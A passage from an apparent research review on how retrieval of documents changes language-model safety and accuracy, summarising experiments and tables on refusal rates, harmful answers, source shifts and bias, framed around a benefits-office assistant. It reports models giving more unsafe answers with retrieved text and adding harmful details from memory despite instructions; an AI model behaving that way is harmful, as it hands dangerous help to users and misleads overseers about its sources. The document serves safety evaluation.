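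Eight of the eleven models were markedly less safe when given the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. If we treat the questions as independent, the margin of error on the second figure is less than one percentage point, so chance can't explain the rise. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge as well as the paragraphs made almost no difference.

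Retrieval also spread the failures to more categories. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Many of the questions that had drawn unsafe answers before still did, so retrieval mostly added to the existing failures.

Harmful paragraphs account for only a small part of this. An and colleagues had two models check each set of five paragraphs, and counted a set as harmful only if both found a harmful answer in it. They then reviewed the flagged sets by hand and removed false alarms. They found that 5.3% of the sets were harmful. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in each case.

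| Model | No documents | Harmless paragraphs | Paragraphs with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
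| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |

For Llama-3-8B, 81.8% of the unsafe answers followed paragraphs that the check labelled harmless. The check leaned towards that label, because a set passed if either model passed it, but missed harmful paragraphs would have to be very common to explain the result. If truly harmless paragraphs left the rate of unsafe answers at 0.3%, and missed harmful ones had the same effect as those the check caught, about a quarter of the sets labelled harmless would have to contain a harmful answer. That is nearly five times the share that the check found.

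An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage on how the police track fleeing cars into advice on evading the police. In other cases the model added harmful details from its own memory, although it had been told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests made on their own, and that a request to summarise sources is too different from those to trigger a refusal. They did not test this explanation.

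To check how closely models keep to documents, they asked harmless questions and supplied random paragraphs, so that a model relying only on the documents would get nothing right. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly from memory, while Llama-3-8B answered 0.3%. Llama-3-8B therefore relied almost entirely on its documents for harmless questions, yet it added material from memory when answering harmful ones. A developer who had tested its faithfulness only on harmless questions would have missed this.

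Reducing the number of documents did not solve the problem. Even a single paragraph noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and unsafe answers became more likely as An and colleagues added more.

There is little reason to expect the same 9.2% from another system, partly because the figure depends on what An and colleagues counted as unsafe. Their categories include unauthorised legal practice and tailored financial advice, which are close to what the benefits assistant is meant to provide. They acknowledge that a system built on legal statutes may be right to answer legal questions.

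### Agents that search Wikipedia or the web

A second experiment, reported in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), compared the same models without retrieval, with a tool for searching Wikipedia and with one for searching the open web. The models decided whether to search and wrote their own queries. They were GPT-4o-mini and four small open models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

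Two of their test sets measured responses to harmful requests, using 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 harmful tasks from SafeArena, in categories such as misinformation, harassment and cybercrime. An automated judge scored the responses. Two other test sets, on social bias, showed a similar decline. Yu and colleagues also tried a safety prompt, which told the model to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, with 95% intervals.

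| Test and model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: Qwen2.5-3B | 96 ± 3 | 68 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 55 ± 9 | 77 ± 8 |
| XSTest: Llama-3.2-3B | 98 ± 2 | 86 ± 5 | 97 ± 3 | 88 ± 5 | 87 ± 5 |
| XSTest: Gemma-3-4B | 98 ± 2 | 79 ± 7 | 83 ± 7 | 78 ± 8 | 93 ± 5 |
| XSTest: Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95 ± 4 | 81 ± 8 | 87 ± 7 | 79 ± 9 | 78 ± 9 |
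| XSTest: GPT-4o-mini | 96 ± 3 | 85 ± 6 | 76 ± 7 | 89 ± 5 | 94 ± 4 |
| SafeArena: Qwen2.5-3B | 90 ± 8 | 62 ± 12 | 68 ± 12 | 67 ± 12 | 65 ± 12 |
| SafeArena: Llama-3.2-3B | 82 ± 6 | 65 ± 8 | 75 ± 7 | 62 ± 8 | 79 ± 7 |
| SafeArena: Gemma-3-4B | 88 ± 6 | 63 ± 8 | 79 ± 7 | 61 ± 8 | 79 ± 7 |
| SafeArena: Mistral-7B v0.3 | 86 ± 8 | 57 ± 11 | 70 ± 11 | 57 ± 11 | 55 ± 11 |
| SafeArena: GPT-4o-mini | 75 ± 8 | 68 ± 9 | 70 ± 9 | 57 ± 10 | 73 ± 9 |

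Averaged over the five models, refusals on XSTest fell from 97% without retrieval to 80% with Wikipedia and 78% with the web. On SafeArena they fell from 84% to 63% and 61%. Nearly all of the drop on these two tests came from adding any retrieval, although Yu and colleagues describe a decline that continues as access to sources broadens. A second web agent, built with different software, averaged 83% on XSTest and 60% on SafeArena.

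The safety prompt restored between a third and a half of the lost refusals on average, but its effect varied widely. With web search, it raised Gemma's refusals on XSTest from 78% to 93% and left Mistral's unchanged. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini refused less often on XSTest after Yu and colleagues added the prompt, although the intervals overlap. A developer can't tell from one model's result whether the same prompt would protect another model.

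A lower refusal rate also overstates the increase in harm, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. On XSTest with Wikipedia, Llama-3.2-3B's refusals fell by 12 points, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5, with overlapping intervals. Qwen2.5-3B's score on SafeArena fell much further, from 4.82 to 3.78.

By the usual formula, the confidence intervals for Qwen on SafeArena correspond to about 55 to 65 scored responses, although the test has 250 tasks. If responses went missing for reasons related to the search tool, the comparison between conditions could be slightly off.

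Yu and colleagues then varied the retrieval. With Llama-3.2-3B, retrieving one document from one search caused most of the decline in safety, and running up to four searches with ten documents each added little to it. Better search queries, which tripled the share of relevant documents found on a separate test, did not make safety worse. Vector retrieval, which the benefits assistant uses, reduced safety more than the Wikipedia search tool did. With vector retrieval, the same model's refusal rate fell from 97% to 68% on XSTest and from 82% to 36% on SafeArena.

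Model size also mattered. Among four versions of Gemma 3, Wikipedia access lowered the refusal rate of the smallest (1 billion parameters) by 31 points on XSTest and 58 on SafeArena. The largest (27 billion) dropped by 6 and 21 points. The trend is encouraging for larger models, but four versions from one family are weak evidence about frontier models.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *SafeSearch* that search agents produced harmful output up to twice as often as the models they were built on. After further training that rewarded only correct answers, the rate rose to as much as three times the original. Harmful output was more common when the agent searched, and more common still when its queries were unsafe. Both patterns are correlations, and an agent may be more likely to search on questions it was already willing to answer.

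Yu and colleagues conclude that the damage is largely independent of what the model retrieves, but their design can't fully support this. Turning a model into a search agent changes its instructions, the number of steps and the text in its prompt at once. The experiment also had no condition with irrelevant documents, since the agents searched for material related to each request.

### Separating the topic from the answer

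Indira Saravanan and Fraser built RAG-Safety-Bench to separate these influences. They removed the retriever and placed chosen Wikipedia articles directly in the prompt. Each of their 346 questions appears in four conditions:

- no documents;
- one article that contains all or part of the harmful answer;
- on-topic articles, usually three, that do not contain the answer;
- random articles, usually three, on harmless subjects such as birds or gardens.

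The questions cover 20 categories, including weapons, financial crime, cyberattacks and self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from articles that contained harmful information, and GPT-4.1-mini checked which articles answered them. The article in the second condition answered the question fully in 58% of cases and partly in the rest. The five models were open and fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

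When An and colleagues added retrieved paragraphs to a question, they lengthened the prompt, brought in related material and sometimes supplied the answer. Comparing the four conditions helps separate the effects of these changes. Comparing random articles with no documents measures the combined effect of the extra text and the new instruction. Comparing on-topic with random articles measures the effect of the subject, and comparing the answer condition with the on-topic one measures the effect of including the answer. The last comparison is slightly confounded because the answer condition has one article and the on-topic condition usually has three.

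All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the article contained the answer and the fewest with random articles, so length alone does not make a model unsafe. With on-topic articles, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B gave unsafe answers at roughly the same rate as without documents, or a lower one. Phi-4's rate rose slightly from a very low level. Only Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more unsafe answers than it did without documents.

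Indira Saravanan and Fraser plot the rates of unsafe answers and give exact figures for a related measure, the percentage of answers that conveyed the specific harmful information in a reference answer.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
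| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

These percentages are higher than the rates of unsafe answers. The judges rated some answers as safe even though they conveyed the reference information, including historical descriptions and explanations that the model labelled as educational. Some of those ratings look mistaken.

The measure can also miss harm, because a model can give dangerous information that differs from the reference. This is why Qwen's figure rises by only 1.4 points (five of 346 questions) with on-topic articles. On one question about chemical weapons, Qwen correctly stated that the on-topic articles lacked the details, then listed practical steps from memory. With random articles, it stated only that the details were missing.

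With 346 questions, the margin of error on a rate near 17% is about four percentage points, so the benchmark could easily miss a small effect of on-topic articles. It would be unlikely to miss an effect as large as the rise from 0.3% to 7.9% that An and colleagues found, which would mean about 27 unsafe answers in 346 instead of one.

### Refusals that depend on missing information

In An and colleagues' results, much of Gemma-7B's apparent safety with retrieval came from failing to use the documents. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 3.4% without documents to 2.2% with harmless paragraphs. To find out why, An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs. Gemma-7B answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while the other ten models answered between 64% and 78% correctly and refused fewer than 5%. Gemma-7B often replied, wrongly,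 that the paragraphs contained nothing relevant. Upgrading to a model that uses documents better could therefore raise the number of unsafe answers.

None of the five models in RAG-Safety-Bench had this problem. Each answered at least 82% of harmless questions correctly when the documents contained the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected the more capable models to also give away more harmful information, but those models tended to give away less (a correlation of −0.70). This is weak evidence, because with only five models a correlation that strong arises by chance about one time in five.

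Capable models still refuse for lack of information when the documents don't contain the answer, as Phi-4 did with the gardening articles. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had another model sort the refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic articles, and still more common with random ones. The rate of unsafe answers with random articles is therefore low partly because those articles lack the information needed to answer.

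Some of these responses were not refusals. Human readers checked 100 responses and agreed with the automated sorting on about 85% of them. In most of the disagreements, the model had apologised for lacking the right documents and then answered anyway from general knowledge. A developer who counts refusals by their opening words would record these answers as safe.

The answer condition avoids this ambiguity because the model has the information, so a refusal can't be due to missing information. The benefits developer could run a similar test for private information by putting the relevant letter in the prompt and asking about another claimant's illness. This would show whether the assistant has kept the illness private only because the retriever never found the letter.

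### Why the experiments disagree

An and colleagues found a large rise in unsafe answers when they added harmless paragraphs, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that most models stayed near their starting rate unless the added text contained the answer. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and graded each page from opposing the request to enabling it. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. Eight open models averaged 1.80 with no page, 1.72 with off-topic pages and 2.91 with an enabling page. Even with an on-topic page that argued against the request, such as a safety warning, they averaged 2.25.

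That seems to support An and colleagues, but the results differed greatly between models. Three of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested were also in RAG-Safety-Bench. With opposing pages, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama-3.1-8B's rise, from 1.76 to 1.93, was not statistically reliable and Gemma-3-12B's score did not rise. Qwen2.5-7B was therefore the exception among the three shared models in both studies, even though the studies used different questions, documents, prompts and judges. Across all eight models, the average rise was about 0.7 points for the four in the Qwen2.5 family and 0.2 for the other four.

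Differences between models are therefore the best-supported explanation. They may not be the only one, because An and colleagues tested no Qwen model and still found large rises. RAG-Safety-Bench tested none of the models that An and colleagues did. The closest pair is Llama-3-8B, which became much less safe when given harmless paragraphs, and its successor Llama-3.1-8B, which did not. Better safety training in the newer version would explain this difference, but nobody has run both versions on the same questions and documents.

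The questions also differ. RAG-Safety-Bench consists mostly of questions about specific facts that a model may not know, and it excludes requests to write harmful content. An and colleagues include such requests, for example for a misleading political speech. A model can write such a speech using harmless background on the subject, so on-topic documents are more likely to help with these requests than with questions about specific facts. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers increased in every category, including those that the two tests share.

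"Harmless" also means something different in each experiment. RAG-Safety-Bench assigns an article that partly answers the question to the answer condition. An and colleagues asked only whether the paragraphs contained a harmful answer, so some of their harmless sets may have included useful fragments. Nawal and colleagues graded pages by stance and relevance, without checking whether a neutral page contained the answer. Their neutral pages raised the scores of both Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B more than opposing pages did, as one would expect if some neutral pages contained usable details.

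The instructions are unlikely to explain why An and colleagues and RAG-Safety-Bench got different results, because both told the model to use only its own knowledge when it had no documents and only the documents when it had some. But this instruction may hide part of the effect of retrieval in RAG-Safety-Bench. On-topic articles can prompt a model to recall harmful information, while the instruction discourages it from using what it recalls, so a rate close to the rate without documents could result from two opposite effects. Gemma-3-12B gave the reference information for 25.7% of questions without documents and only 8.7% with on-topic articles, so the instruction, or the model's habit of reporting that the documents lack an answer, seems to have strongly restrained it. An and colleagues found that lifting the restriction changed little for their models, but RAG-Safety-Bench did not test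 this.

Search agents have different instructions, which helps to explain the size of the declines Yu and colleagues report. Nawal and colleagues compared putting a page in the model's prompt with having the model fetch the same page. The average score was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 with the page already in the prompt, and 2.66 when the model had to fetch it as part of the harmful request. Most of the rise therefore came from the text, and a smaller part from fetching it. When the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request in a later turn, the average was 2.44.

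Judges are probably a minor factor. Each group used the same judging method in all its conditions, so an overly strict method would have inflated the figures both with and without documents. The three judges in RAG-Safety-Bench often disagreed about individual answers but produced broadly the same pattern across conditions. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the choice of measure matters more than the judge, since they report refusals as well as harm.

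Yu and colleagues' claim that the retrieved content hardly matters is the hardest to defend. RAG-Safety-Bench and Nawal and colleagues both included irrelevant text, and neither found that it made models less safe overall. It is still unclear how often harmless text on a dangerous subject makes models less safe. Testing the RAG-Safety-Bench models on An and colleagues' questions, with the stricter check on documents, would do much to answer this.

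### Models and conditions not yet tested

Most of the evidence comes from small or old models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking them the benchmark's questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and they invited researchers with internal access to run the benchmark. Nawal and colleagues did test six closed models with opposing pages. Scores rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, by 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Strong safety training may therefore keep the effect small in some commercial models, but evidently not in all of them.

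Two searches of research preprints in October 2026, which did not cover company reports or news, found no replication on the frontier models of 2026. The older results give developers who use those models a reason to test with documents in the prompt, but they don't show how often the newer models will fail.

Few of the experiments measured how much answers vary between runs. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their benchmark once, with random word choice switched off. An and colleagues recorded one response per question in each setting of their main experiment. Zhan and colleagues repeated their tests three times.

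The questions were mostly plain requests for something harmful, apart from a small attack experiment by An and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also ran 250 harmless prompts through Llama-3.2-3B and found no significant change in safety when the model used web search. But their scale measured harmful or offensive content, so a polite answer that gave the wrong appeal deadline would have scored well.

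The documents were in English, and the main comparisons used Wikipedia, apart from the web pages used by Yu and colleagues and by Nawal and colleagues. Wikipedia articles are public, edited and written for general readers. A benefits office's letters and internal manuals are none of these, so tests with Wikipedia articles can't show how a model would behave with them.

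## Experiments that change the document source

If the benefits office adds an eleventh manual and changes nothing else, the retrieved documents can change even for the 300 questions the assistant has already answered safely. The prompt has room for only a few chunks, and chunks from the new manual can displace those from the old ones.

### How a source can cause a failure

The table lists ways in which a new source can alter the answers, and the kind of failure that each makes likelier.

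| What the new source contains | What happens in the system | Likelier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar vocabulary | The retriever misses the right passage | Unsupported statement, or a needless refusal |
| Near-duplicates | Copies of one page crowd out the page with the exception | False statement |
| Conflicting documents | The model follows one rule and ignores the other | False statement with a genuine source |
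| Outdated versions | The model repeats a rule that no longer applies | False statement that is faithful to the document |
| No answer to the question | The model fills the gap from memory | Unsupported statement |
| Another language | The retriever matches question and passage poorly, or the model mistranslates a legal term | False or unsupported statement |
| Tables and scans | Chunking separates a figure from its heading, or text recognition misreads it | False statement, often a wrong amount or date |
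| Dangerous information | The documents supply details that the model lacks or would withhold | Help with a harmful request |
| Personal records | A retrieved letter brings private details into the prompt | Disclosure |

Most of these lead to false statements, which are the main danger for the benefits assistant. A faithfulness check would miss some of those statements, such as a superseded rule repeated word for word.

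The contents of a source also limit which harmful requests it can help with. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model write questions from the harmful material in Wikipedia, their full set had 304 questions on explosives and only seven on radiological weapons. A company's chemistry notes or a police archive would give a different mix of questions.

### Retrievers outside their training data

Researchers have tested the effect of unfamiliar vocabulary for longer than that of any other change in document source. *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, tested ten retrievers on 18 public datasets from varied subjects, without further training on those subjects. BM25, the word-matching formula, was a robust baseline, and retrievers that compare vectors often did worse. Slower systems that re-rank the first results or compare query and passage in finer detail did best on average.

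*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) attributes the weakness to how an embedding model, the part that turns text into vectors, learns what words mean. A vector retriever beats word matching on data similar to its training data. But in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset in BEIR, common words can have technical meanings, and the embedding model may represent them by their everyday meanings. BM25 avoids this error because it looks for the word itself. For example, a benefits manual might use "passporting" to mean that one benefit gives automatic access to another, and an embedding model could put that passage near advice on travel documents.

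*Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) provided reference versions of the main kinds of retriever and an official leaderboard. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a broader leaderboard, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), has since become the usual place to compare embedding models. Developers can pick a top-ranked model from a public leaderboard, but the model's score comes from particular collections.

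Newer models still have this problem. *CustomIR* (2025) compares two embedding models on Wikipedia passages and on emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. Both models scored close to the maximum on Wikipedia, which was probably in their training data, and much lower on the emails. Office letters and internal notes are more like the emails, so a retrieval test on Wikipedia is likely to overstate how well the benefits assistant retrieves them.

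*Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) compared 22 embedding models on patents and reports a large drop in retrieval performance when the search crossed from one technical field to another. Larger models didn't solve the problem, as those with 12 billion parameters had similar relative drops. On an external collection, the drop reached about 90%. Combining the vector scores with BM25 left it roughly unchanged, and further training on the researchers' own patents generally made retrieval across fields worse. A benefits developer who tuned the retriever on ten manuals could therefore make it less reliable on a new one.

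Pages with tables and diagrams need a retriever that works from images of the pages. ViDoRe V3, a benchmark for such retrievers, covers ten professional fields and keeps two of its ten test sets private so that developers can't tune their models to them. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports that the leading model in February 2026 scored 63.42 on a scale of 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect ranking. The score rewards placing relevant pages near the top.

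### The same system in different fields

Retrieval scores show only whether the system found the right passage. *OmniBench-RAG* (Liang, Zhou and Wang, 2025) measured whether the answers were correct. A Qwen model answered the same questions in nine fields, with and without documents. Some questions came from built-in sets, and software generated the others by combining Wikipedia facts using logical rules. The documents were mainly research papers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

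| Field | Without documents | With documents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 51.1 | 68.2 | +17.1 |
| People | 41.6 | 58.3 | +16.7 |
| Nature | 53.3 | 65.1 | +11.7 |
| Technology | 57.1 | 67.9 | +10.7 |
| History | 42.5 | 45.1 | +2.6 |
| Society | 67.3 | 69.1 | +1.8 |
| Geography | 78.0 | 79.2 | +1.3 |
| Health | 70.0 | 51.7 | −18.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.9 | 51.3 | −25.6 |

The two large losses don't show in the average change, which is a gain of two points. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right if the two answers were equally common. With documents in the prompt, the model did little better than that on health and mathematics.

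Liang and colleagues think chunking probably broke up the logical steps that rule-based subjects depend on. If they are right, chunking may break up benefits rules too. But they did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that the research papers may not have contained the answers to questions built from Wikipedia, and may have distracted a model that already knew many of the answers. The geography results count somewhat against this simpler explanation, since the model started at 78% on that subject and its score did not fall.

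The losses within health and mathematics are informative because the questions stayed the same when documents were added. Comparisons between fields are weaker evidence because both the questions and the documents differ. Liang and colleagues also tested only one model and did not report the number of questions per field or margins of error.

In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared embedding models on documents about military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering, using 500 questions for each collection. They measured how often the right chunk appeared in the first ten results and how high it ranked. Standing on the MTEB leaderboard only partly predicted the results. The Qwen3 embedding models did well on both the leaderboard and these collections, but Google's gemini-embedding-001, third on MTEB at the time, did worse than other models on the collections. BGE-M3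 roughly matched the smallest Qwen3 model despite ranking much lower on the leaderboard.

Which collection was hardest depended on the retriever. Most embedding models found fewer of the right chunks in the cybersecurity documents, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models did much better there than on the other two collections. A developer who had tested one retriever on military manuals could not have predicted its rank on the cybersecurity documents.

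Gao and colleagues then used the same retriever throughout and compared the language models' answers. Several models, including GPT-4.1, were much less accurate on cybersecurity than on the other subjects, but the cybersecurity answers were generally more faithful to the retrieved chunks. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models knew less about cybersecurity and relied more on the documents. When the retriever finds the wrong chunks, a model that relies on them gives answers that are faithful to the chunks but wrong. A developer who measured only faithfulness would have mistaken the cybersecurity results for an improvement.

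Gao and colleagues also used GPT-5 to look for the reasons behind imperfect answers. It found fabricated facts in 2.6% of answers about military operations, 7.4% about cybersecurity and 8.4% about bridge engineering. The last two rates are about three times the first, and with 500 questions per subject, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These are not rates of harm, since a fabricated detail may be trivial. Gao and colleagues also checked GPT-5's judgements by hand on only 30 answers.

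### Altered documents and missing answers

Switching to documents from another field changes many things at once. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to known passages. They tested nine models on 6,000 of the questions they built from company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. For each question, they made two altered copies of the passage containing the answer. In one, a language model translated the text into another language and back, which changed the wording but was meant to keep the answer. In the other, they deleted the words or sentence containing the answer. They also tested the models with the top three passages from each of three real retrievers.

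Zeng and colleagues counted a response as robust if the model gave the right answer when that answer was in its memory or the passage, and otherwise responded that it had no such information. When they reworded the questions but kept the original passages, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.65 out of 1. When they kept the questions but altered the passages, the scores were between 0.36 and 0.51, and every model did worse than it had on reworded questions. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored even lower on passages from the real retrievers, so Zeng and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call documents the weakest point for all models.

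Some of the low scores may also reflect the scoring rule. The models were instructed to answer strictly from the passages, but a model that could answer from memory lost the point if it followed that instruction when the passage lacked the answer. For the benefits assistant, saying that the manual doesn't give the deadline is usually the safe response. RARE's scores therefore don't measure the share of unsafe answers, although they show that small changes to a passage can alter how a model responds.

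Robustness also varied by subject. The models were most robust on company filings and least robust on economic surveys. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the standard terms and figures in filings and the varied vocabulary and complex causal claims in the surveys. Dates may also have contributed. The surveys run from 2020 to 2025, while the other documents cover only 2024 and 2025, so a retriever could more easily return an earlier survey of the right country. RARE does not separate the effect of dates from the effect of subject. An experiment that puts a superseded page and its replacement in the same prompt would be more useful to an office with a folder of old guidance.

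### Test questions that a model writes

A developer who wants to test every new source needs questions for each one, and writing them by hand takes a long time. Gao et al. and Zeng et al. both had language models write the questions and reference answers from the documents. The benefits developer could do the same with the eleventh manual in an afternoon.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, checked whether such tests lead to the same choices as human-written ones. They used two datasets based on Wikipedia and two sets of documents from a software company, Pegasystems. For each of the four they had about 100 human questions and 100 that GPT-4o had written. They ranked several versions of a system on both kinds of question and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ.

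When the versions differed only in their retriever settings, the rankings mostly agreed. The average τ was 0.84 on one measure of shared wording, and 0.67 on both a second such measure and a measure of similar meaning. With four versions, a τ of 0.67 means that the two rankings disagreed on one of the six pairs. There was almost no agreement (0.08) on a measure of whether the most relevant chunks came first. A single chunk was usually enough to answer the model-written questions, but the human-written ones often needed more.

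When the versions differed in their language model, the two kinds of test often disagreed, and some rankings were partly reversed. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's questions may favour GPT-4o's own style of answer, and that models respond differently to how a question is worded. The human tests were also imperfect. For the company's documents, an expert made the reference answers by correcting an existing assistant's replies, so these answers may favour models that write like that assistant.

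For a safety claim, the difficulty of the questions matters more than the ranking. Every version scored lower on the human-written questions than on the model-written ones. A model that writes a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words, which makes the passage easy to retrieve. Claimants don't know the manual's vocabulary, so a test with model-written questions would hide the weakness that BEIR exposed.

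Model-written tests also tend to leave out questions that the documents can't answer. On two comparison datasets in Gao and colleagues' study, an automated judge rated over 99% of the generated questions as answerable from the passage, but only 62% and 74% of the human-written ones. Part of that difference arises because their software discards any generated question that fails the same check. A bound calculated from such questions is little evidence of how the system would answer a widow whose situation the manual doesn't mention. The developer could test some of these cases with little effort by using questions from real letters, and by removing the page that answers a question and asking it again, much as Zeng and colleagues did.

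### From wrong answers to harm

Most of these experiments measure retrieval or accuracy, and the step from there to harm depends on what the assistant does when the documents fail it. Call it a gap when the retrieved documents lack the correct answer. Then

Pr[unsafe] = Pr[gap] · Pr[unsafe | gap] + Pr[no gap] · Pr[unsafe | no gap]

Retrieval experiments provide evidence about Pr[gap], which can change sharply with the source. Suppose the eleventh manual raises it from 5% to 20%. No extra claimants are harmed if the assistant always admits the gap, but if it gives a harmful guess half the time, the first term rises from 2.5% to 10%. The experiments are good evidence that a clean result may not carry over to a new source, but they don't provide an estimate of how many claimants would lose money.

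A few studies measured a kind of harm directly. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) asked 16 language models questions that invite a stereotype. In one, a man and a woman are late for a meeting and the question is who the secretary was. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Each model answered without retrieval and with ten sentences from each of three collections: stereotypes, their opposites, and both together. The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of opposite ones, so 0 means no lean either way. The table gives five models' scores for gender.

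| Model | No retrieval | Stereotypes | Both | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

All 16 models leaned further towards stereotypes with the stereotyped collection, and for ten of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. With the opposite sentences, 13 models moved the other way. Zhang and colleagues report the same amplification in Japanese and Chinese. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct showed almost no lean without documents, so it would have passed a test that didn't include them. The collections had much more influence when the question did not give the facts needed to answer it.

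Those collections were extreme, and each document was a single sentence. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) used two ordinary sources, a set of Wikipedia articles and a large collection of web pages. On its main bias measure, where lower is better, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 2.72 without documents, 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with the web pages. Retrieval slightly reduced bias, and the choice of source made almost no difference. Yu and colleagues' search agents likewise refused harmful requests about as often with the open web as with Wikipedia.

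When Parihar and Cheng told the model to reason step by step, the documents appeared to raise its bias instead of lowering it. Its bias score was 2.77 without documents, 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with the web pages. They ran each experiment once, so small differences may be noise, but the reversal appeared with both sources.

Large changes in harm occurred between collections that differed sharply in content relevant to that harm. The benefits developer therefore has reason to worry less about adding another well-edited manual and more about adding an archive of letters or a folder of old guidance. None of these studies measured how often harmful advice occurred across an organisation's real collections, so the developer would have to label answers from the new source themselves.

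## Experiments that change the prompt or the pipeline settings

Even if the benefits assistant keeps its ten sources, the developer may shorten the prompt, retrieve ten chunks instead of five or add a stage that re-ranks the results. Claimants also word the same question in different ways.

Wording can affect an answer through the model and through the retriever. A reworded query q can affect both, whereas a new line in the developer's instruction i usually affects only the model. If a language model rewrites the query before the search, the developer's rewriting instructions can also change the retrieved set D_k.

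To separate the effect of rewording a question on the model from its effect on retrieval, a developer can first reword the question but keep the original documents in the prompt. Any consistent change in the answer then comes from the model. If the developer then lets the retriever search again with the reworded question, any further change comes from the new documents.

### Paraphrased questions

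In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often a model's answer changes when the prompt changes but the question doesn't. They call the share of questions that get at least two different answers "ambiguity". On Med-HALT, a medical multiple-choice test without retrieval, they shuffled the order of the answer options. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy stayed close to 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but its answer changed on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its answer changed on only 31%. Average accuracy can therefore look stable while many individual answers change.

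They then added retrieval on two datasets based on Wikipedia and used software to paraphrase the questions. Retrieval made more answers consistently correct. But many questions that models had always got wrong now had answers that varied with the wording, while fewer went from varying to always wrong. The retriever was also more likely to return different documents for different paraphrases when a question's answers were unstable. This is a correlation, and harder questions might have both problems, but it is consistent with paraphrasing changing the answers by changing which documents are retrieved.

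The retriever was BM25, which matches words, so replacing a word can directly change its results. A vector retriever like the benefits assistant's may be less sensitive to such changes. Ganesh and colleagues also tested fairly old models on multiple-choice questions, and they did not check that the paraphrases kept their meaning.

The 1% bound for the benefits assistant covers differences in wording on average if the developer drew the 300 questions at random from claimants' letters, but not if colleagues wrote them. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the widow "two months" for one in five wordings of her question. A test that asks her question once has an 80% chance of missing the error.

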